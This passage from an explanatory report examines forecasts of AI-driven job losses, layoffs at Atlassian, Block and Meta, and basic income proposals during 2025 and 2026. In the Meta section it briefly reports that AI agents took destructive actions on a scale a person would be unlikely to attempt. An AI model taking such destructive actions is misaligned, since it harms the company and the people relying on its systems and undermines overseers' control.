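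Even if there had been no sign of job losses, that would not have refuted a forecast about the next one to five years. But Lightcap's complaint is a fair criticism of how Amodei made his case. If the damage is expected to come almost overnight, a lack of earlier job losses doesn't count against the warning, so the warning needs other evidence, such as a measured rate at which agents are taking over office tasks, which Amodei did not give Axios.

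The absence of visible harm becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Peter McCrory of Anthropic had found no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. The finding comes from Amodei's own company, but it is weak evidence about beginners. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected more entry-level job losses by then. So in June 2025 he may have been closer to Amodei's view than the exchange on stage suggested.

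### Altman's case for more work

Newton challenged Lightcap with messages from listeners who said they were junior coders, had just been laid off and did not feel good about their prospects. Newton admitted that they were a small part of the economy, but said others would be affected too if OpenAI's models became as good as Altman was promising. The messages were suggestive at best as a counterexample, since a layoff alone isn't proof that AI caused it, and Sarah's first job had gone to cheaper workers.

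Altman accepted that some jobs would go, perhaps "whole categories of jobs", and said each loss would be extremely painful for the person concerned. Barchart put his warning of "real pain" in its headline. Altman also conceded that the change would probably come faster than earlier technological shifts. But he argued that society has too much inertia for half the jobs to vanish in a year, or even in five. Newton had made much the same point in May, when he noted how slowly online shopping had spread.

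Altman argued mainly that the world wants far more code than people can write. He said companies that had expected to need fewer programmers were now saying they needed more. He imagined a firm making 100 times as much product with 10 times as many people and earning 30 times as much, even with lower prices. Beyond software, he thought people would never run out of things to want from each other, and said someone from the fairly recent past would hardly recognise hosting a podcast as a job.

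His figures were only an illustration, but they assume a very large increase in demand. If 10 times the staff produce 100 times the output, each person produces 10 times as much. If that output brings in 30 times the revenue, the price has fallen by 70 percent, and customers would have to buy 100 times as much software at the lower price. If they bought 10 times as much, the firm would need the same number of people as before, and if they bought five times as much, it would need half.

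In *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) connects this kind of reasoning to the Jevons paradox, named after economist William Stanley Jevons. More efficient steam engines made coal cheaper to use, and people burned more of it. The analogy holds for programmers as long as more code requires more programmers, just as those engines still required coal. If an agent can write the extra code by itself, demand for code can grow enormously without creating jobs.

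Both executives had described something close to that earlier in the interview. Altman looked forward to copies of OpenAI's o3 model running constantly in the background, drafting replies to overnight email and attempting the remaining items on a to-do list. He wanted to approve the results himself, which kept a person involved as the one giving orders. Lightcap's personal measure of business in an age of superintelligence was a single founder building a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The salespeople, engineers and accountants it would need today could be "built into the system", so the company could meet a great deal of new demand without hiring any of them.

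Some evidence supports Altman. Axios reported that in the year to May 2026, software engineering openings on the job site Indeed rose more than 18 percent while openings overall fell 4.3 percent, so demand for programmers had not collapsed. But the total does not separate senior jobs from junior ones, and a company that hires like Anthropic could add to it without employing any beginners. When work gets cheaper, employers can also do the same amount with fewer resources or do more with what they have, as Amodei put it in remarks Fortune reported in May 2026. He said the second option takes creativity. Joseph, the finance chief, hoped to do more while employing fewer people.

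Altman was especially optimistic about young workers. He expected entry-level people to do best because they were the most fluent with the tools and the most able to think in new ways. Lightcap added that companies worried far less about them than about the employee of 30 years who does a routine job in a fixed way and sees no point in learning AI.

Joseph's frustration with his staff fits Lightcap's description, but in the payroll data so far, young workers are the ones who have lost ground. Long-serving staff may keep their jobs even if they adopt AI slowly, because they know the business and are already employed there. Fluency with AI helps people only if an employer is willing to hire them. It could matter more later, if companies begin replacing existing staff as well as leaving junior posts empty.

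OpenAI had commercial reasons to be reassuring. It sells to employers, and Lightcap ran that business. Managers would find it harder to get workers to use a product whose maker expected it to replace them, and fear of mass unemployment could strengthen calls for taxes like the one Amodei had proposed. Lightcap described the reluctant older worker as an "addressable problem" for OpenAI, which offers companies both the tools and help in using them. Anthropic's interest is partly the opposite, since Amodei's warning also advertises Claude. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, also had an interest in the argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Paris on 11 June that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said about AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

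Each company could have described its own hiring, which is easier to check than a forecast. Krieger had volunteered that information about Anthropic, but the hosts did not ask Altman or Lightcap whether OpenAI was hiring more or fewer junior engineers.

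## Layoffs, income support and revised forecasts, July 2025 to September 2026

By early 2026, predictions of AI job losses were moving share prices. On 13 February, in Hard Fork's *‘Something Big Is Happening’ + A.I. Rocks the Romance Novel Industry* (2026), Roose and Newton discussed a sell-off in software stocks and a viral essay about job displacement. Two weeks later they discussed an essay from Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, which imagined a near future in which AI agents caused huge job losses and wrecked the businesses of companies the essay named. Shares in DoorDash, American Express and Blackstone each fell about 8 percent or more. Roose was unimpressed by the essay's logic and called the moment an era of "market moving science fiction".

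### Korinek on markets and wages

Hard Fork's *Is A.I. Eating the Labor Market?* (2026), released on 27 February, featured Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek had sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since April 2025, which Roose mentioned when introducing him. That tie doesn't explain his outlook, because he argued in 2017, before Anthropic existed, that highly advanced AI would be more likely to replace workers than to help them.

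Korinek said the evidence that AI had affected jobs or productivity was still thin. The measured effects were fractions of a percent, and economists disputed even those. Newton cited a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of 6,000 executives. About 70 percent of their companies used AI, yet 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity. That matched what Korinek heard from executives, who were still working out how to turn impressive demonstrations into reliable everyday work.

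The fall in share prices was therefore poor evidence that AI was taking jobs. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a company can lose value when investors fear a cheaper competitor, even if no employees leave. Korinek thought investors were acting on emotion, but also that they were belatedly recognizing something real.

Newton asked about the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so that any job a machine takes is permanently lost. Korinek agreed that it was a fallacy but thought the more useful question was how much human labour employers want in total. While AI mostly helps people do their work, it can make them more valuable. Once it can do the work instead of them, demand for labour may fall, lowering employment, wages or both. In a milder version, wages grow more slowly than the economy, so workers receive a shrinking share of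 income. Which version happens depends partly on how fast automation comes, and Korinek said no data could yet settle it.

The Citrini essay called growth that never reaches workers "ghost GDP". Korinek thought the idea was sound for an economy with human-level AI. He thought growth might reach low double digits in a very optimistic case, but only if robots could also do physical work, since most of the economy is not people sitting at computers. Amodei had described to Axios a future with 10 percent growth and 20 percent of people out of work. If Korinek is right, AI agents that do only office work might cause that unemployment without that growth.

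Roose doubted that businesses were adopting AI any faster than before, because security and privacy worries held them back. Korinek said today's abilities would eventually spread through the economy, but the best systems would have improved by then, so the gap between them and the systems in general use might even widen. His view is hard to test in the short run because it is consistent with a quiet job market now and a bad one later.

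He said he was watching the general ability of the models, whether they become able to learn on the job, and the length of task they can complete, which was then doubling about every seven months. These indicators track the technology but don't show whether employers are using it to replace people. To find that out, the hosts looked at particular companies three weeks later.

### Layoffs at Atlassian and Block

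In Hard Fork's *‘A.I.-Washing’ Layoffs? + Why L.L.M.s Can’t Write Well + Tokenmaxxing* (2026), released on 20 March, Roose and Newton asked whether AI was really behind a run of technology layoffs.

Atlassian, the project-management software company, had cut 1,600 jobs, 10 percent of its staff, partly to pay for more investment in AI. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said AI was not replacing people, but that it would be "disingenuous" to pretend AI didn't change the skills the company needed or the number of roles in some areas. Newton thought this was honest and excused Atlassian, although he wanted to know which jobs it had cut.

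He also pointed to the steep fall in Atlassian's share price. Some investors expected customers to use AI to build their own versions of its tools, or at least to stop paying as much for them. If that fear drove the layoffs, the company cut costs because AI threatened its revenue, not because AI was doing any of the 1,600 people's work. Such layoffs provide little evidence about Amodei's forecast, which depends on AI being able to do the job.

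AI was a less convincing explanation for the layoffs at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, which had cut about 4,000 jobs, or 40 percent of its workforce. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said the business was strong but "something has changed", and that he preferred to act at once rather than cut gradually over months or years. Newton admitted he was biased against Dorsey because he missed the old Twitter, which Dorsey co-founded. But he also noted that Block had tripled its workforce from about 3,800 in 2019 and, five months before the layoffs, had spent $68 million on flying 8,000 people to an event with Jay-Z. Overhiring could explain the whole reduction, since Block would still have roughly 6,000 employees afterward, over 50 percent more than in 2019.

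Block's shares rose 17 percent the day after the announcement and later gave up some of the gain. Investors often welcome cost cuts, so the rise doesn't prove that they believed Dorsey's explanation, but it gives other chief executives a reason to offer the same one. Roose said a company that appeared to be investing heavily in AI looked as if it had a plan. This reminded Newton of the crypto boom, when companies could raise their share price by adding a crypto term to their name.

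Overall, Newton thought companies kept naming AI as a significant factor in layoffs, and "sooner or later, I do think we're going to have to believe them." But repeating the claim adds little evidence while the stock market rewards companies for making it. Details of which roles disappeared, and whether the same work still got done, would be more convincing.

He also asked whether the cause mattered to someone who was out of a job either way. It matters a great deal for predicting future layoffs, because those that undo pandemic overhiring end when the surplus is gone, whereas those caused by AI would continue as it improved.

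Newton pursued these questions that summer in a series of interviews for Platformer. Most of the technology executives he spoke to expected jobs to change rather than disappear, though one founder, Eugenia Kuyda of Wabi, had stopped hiring junior engineers. In *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told him that even a company might not know how much AI had to do with its own layoffs, since it could be hopeful about AI, overstaffed and nervous about the economy at the same time.

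### Meta's plan and its collapse

When the March episode came out, Reuters had reported that Meta was preparing to cut 20 percent or more of its staff, as many as 16,000 people, but Meta had not yet announced anything. The company called the report speculative, which Roose took as confirmation.

Mark Zuckerberg had told investors that one very talented person could now do projects that used to need a big team. Newton was unconvinced that Meta as a whole had made such gains. The company had abandoned one AI model, Behemoth, and was delaying the next, Avocado, because of poor performance. It also planned to spend $135 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, and Newton thought big layoffs would reassure investors that it still had some expenses under control.

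Roose said companies like Meta were moving money from wages to AI infrastructure rather than reducing their total costs, betting that AI would eventually do the work of the people they had let go. A venture capitalist had told him that some AI start-ups already spent more on AI tools than on payroll. At Meta, though, the wages could cover only a small part of the bill. Even if each of the 16,000 employees cost $500,000 a year, cutting them all would save $8 billion, about 6 percent of the planned spending. Newton's explanation, that the layoffs were a signal to investors, fits those numbers better.

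Roose also found it odd that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had the strongest models, weren't the ones laying people off en masse. Newton replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had far fewer employees to begin with.

Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May, Axios reported, about half the number in the March reports. The reason emerged in August, when Katie Paul of Reuters published an investigation based on internal documents, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Meta had been working on a reorganisation called Project OT, in which AI agents would do much of the daily work and small teams would supervise them. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), the company planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November. Zuckerberg called off preparations for the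 second round hours before the first began. The 20 percent reported in March may have been the total for both rounds.

Some teams could have shrunk by 60 percent. Newton later described this as a plan to cut up to 60 percent of the company, but Meta told Reuters that the figure applied only to particular teams and included people it would have moved to other jobs.

Meta's internal figures are the most useful evidence in the episode. Over a year, changes to Meta's code rose 220 percent, while new or improved features that reached users rose 36 percent, so each feature took about 2.4 times as many code changes as before. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40 percent, and the time staff spent fixing them rose 70 percent. Agents had also taken destructive actions on a scale that a person would have been unlikely to attempt. The 36 percent rise in features is still substantial,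 but anyone who judged the agents by how much code they wrote would have badly overestimated how many engineers Meta could do without.

Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, attributed the failure to AI that wasn't good enough, and Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, also stressed the disappointing agents. Reuters gave equal weight to a revolt by employees, who were especially angry about software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents to do human work. In March, Newton had said that repeated layoffs seemed to have made Meta's workforce quieter. Roose had wondered whether technology workers might finally unionise, as he had predicted a year or two earlier. Meta's staff resisted without a union, though it's unclear whether they would have succeeded if the agents had worked.

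Clara Shih, who used to run Meta's business AI group, saw much better results from AI agents. She was the last guest in Newton's series (Newton, 2026, *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*). In autumn 2025 she watched one or two people with AI agents take over early product work that had required researchers, designers, product managers and three kinds of engineer. She began taking down advertisements for entry-level jobs because she no longer needed to fill them. Shih now runs a non-profit that helps entry-level workers, so she has some incentive to present the problem as serious, but she was describing her own hiring decisions.

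Her account is compatible with the Reuters investigation, because building a prototype is easier than safely changing software that billions of people use, and withdrawing a vacancy is easier than removing an employee. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR also saw AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Meta's withdrawn vacancies became public only because Shih talked about them, whereas its cancelled layoffs made headlines.

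### Andrew Yang's case for a basic income

If AI does take large numbers of jobs, people will need another source of income. The hosts discussed this with Andrew Yang on 24 April in Hard Fork's *Tim Cook’s Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* (2026). Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month to protect Americans from automation. By 2026, people who agreed on little else supported the idea. Elon Musk wanted a "universal high income", and OpenAI had published its own proposal. Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate whom the AI industry was spending millions to defeat, was calling for an "AI dividend".

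Yang now suggested about $1,200 a month for every American, funded partly by a tax on AI. He wanted to move taxes away from human labour, because income tax discourages employers from hiring and people from working. He was exasperated that Amodei had offered to pay a token tax and Congress had not accepted. Yang also thought people would feel better about AI if its profits reached their bank accounts.

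The payment would be $14,400 a year per person, or about $4.9 trillion for 340 million people. Amodei's 3 percent token tax could raise that only if AI companies had revenue of about $163 trillion a year, more than five times what the US economy produced in 2025. Yang expected output to pass $100,000 per person, in which case the payments would take about a seventh of it. Broad taxes, such as the consumption tax he proposed in 2020, could conceivably raise that much, but a levy on AI companies alone would fall far short.

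One of the hosts objected that a job also gives people somewhere to go, a sense of belonging and a purpose, and that they might stay angry at AI companies even after the cheques arrived. Yang agreed that a cheque doesn't replace a job. He hoped people would use the money to start businesses, charities or sewing clubs that provided those things. He had argued with Bernie Sanders about the alternative, a government guarantee of a job for everyone, which he thought would be paternalistic.

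Two guests in Newton's series were less keen on a basic income. Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expected a long "messy middle" in which most jobs survive but well-paid office workers suffer concentrated losses. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she asked why anyone would keep building houses or staffing hospitals if everybody received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. Yang's $1,200 is much too small to create that problem, but it would also do little for an engineer with a mortgage. Kinder preferred wage insurance for older workers and apprenticeships for young ones, and she wanted companies that cut junior staff to be required to fund the apprenticeships. Edwards wanted unemployment benefits that last longer and are easier to get. She objected that a basic income leaves health care and child care as expensive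 as before.

The hosts also asked Yang about Bores's plan, which would tax AI companies directly and begin payments only as certain harms appeared. Yang said he would applaud any dividend. Waiting for a trigger would avoid spending trillions on a crisis that might not come, but choosing the trigger would be difficult. A rule tied to the national unemployment rate would have paid nothing so far to young people who were losing ground in jobs exposed to AI.

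Roose told Yang that AI was already replacing jobs, even if some economic data didn't show it, and cited companies that had blamed AI for layoffs. A month earlier, he and Newton had found good reasons to doubt several of those companies' explanations. Roose also acknowledged that in 2018 he and Yang had mainly expected automation to affect truck drivers and shop workers, whereas coders and paralegals now seemed likely to be affected first.

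Asked about Amodei's forecast, Yang said he had put the figure at 20 to 30 percent in five years, which he considered a little lower than Amodei's. He then mentioned that the country had 70 million white-collar workers. If he meant 20 to 30 percent of all of them, he was predicting the loss of 14 to 21 million jobs. Amodei's forecast was for half of entry-level jobs, which would be fewer unless entry-level jobs made up at least 40 percent of white-collar work. Yang's forecast may therefore have been the more drastic one.

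### The forecasters' revisions

Amodei repeated his forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. Anthropic's own research that month was less alarming. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported on a sample from 2 million conversations with Claude and concluded that AI was changing how people worked rather than whether they worked.

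By 5 May, Amodei sounded more optimistic too. Speaking alongside JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, noted that he drew on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If a person must still do a tenth of the work, output per person can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is. As in Altman's example of the software firm, jobs would then be preserved only if demand grew as much as output per person.

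This message was softer than the 2025 forecast but doesn't contradict it. In many professions, junior staff do the routine 90 percent and senior staff do the rest. Lichtenberg gave the example of law firms, where partners could prosper while first-year associates lose the document review they used to do. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption", which would leave people less time to find the new work.

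Amodei qualified his forecast in May but did not withdraw it. In June, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. A policy paper from Anthropic made the point more conditionally, stating that AI may become a general substitute for human labour if its abilities continue to advance. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence or because gloomy predictions had become politically damaging, but neither explanation accounts well for what he said in June.

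Altman went further in revising his view. In late May, he told the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level job losses. According to Axios, he also took back his earlier projection that whole categories of jobs would disappear, and said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. A slower start than he expected is a good reason to lower the forecast for the next year or two, but a weaker one for ruling out heavy losses later, when the models will be better.

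The most detailed case against an imminent crisis came from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory. In an essay published on X in July, he found no material rise in US unemployment due to AI. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June, there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades. McCrory argued that AI's abilities remained "stubbornly jagged", and he found no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which people used Claude for every task. People who knew a subject well also got more out of Claude and recovered better when it made mistakes, which suggests that Claude still adds to expertise more than it replaces it.

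That last finding is less comforting for beginners, who have the least expertise. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. He also said the outlook could change dramatically if AI began to automate innovation. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how much damage to expect and how soon, much as Newton and Roose did in May 2025.

McCrory did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. If he is right, Amodei's original forecast would have only 34 months, from July 2027 to May 2030, to come true. For unemployment to reach even 10 percent in that time, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly 290,000 a month, compared with 164,000 a month if the increase had started when Amodei spoke to Axios.
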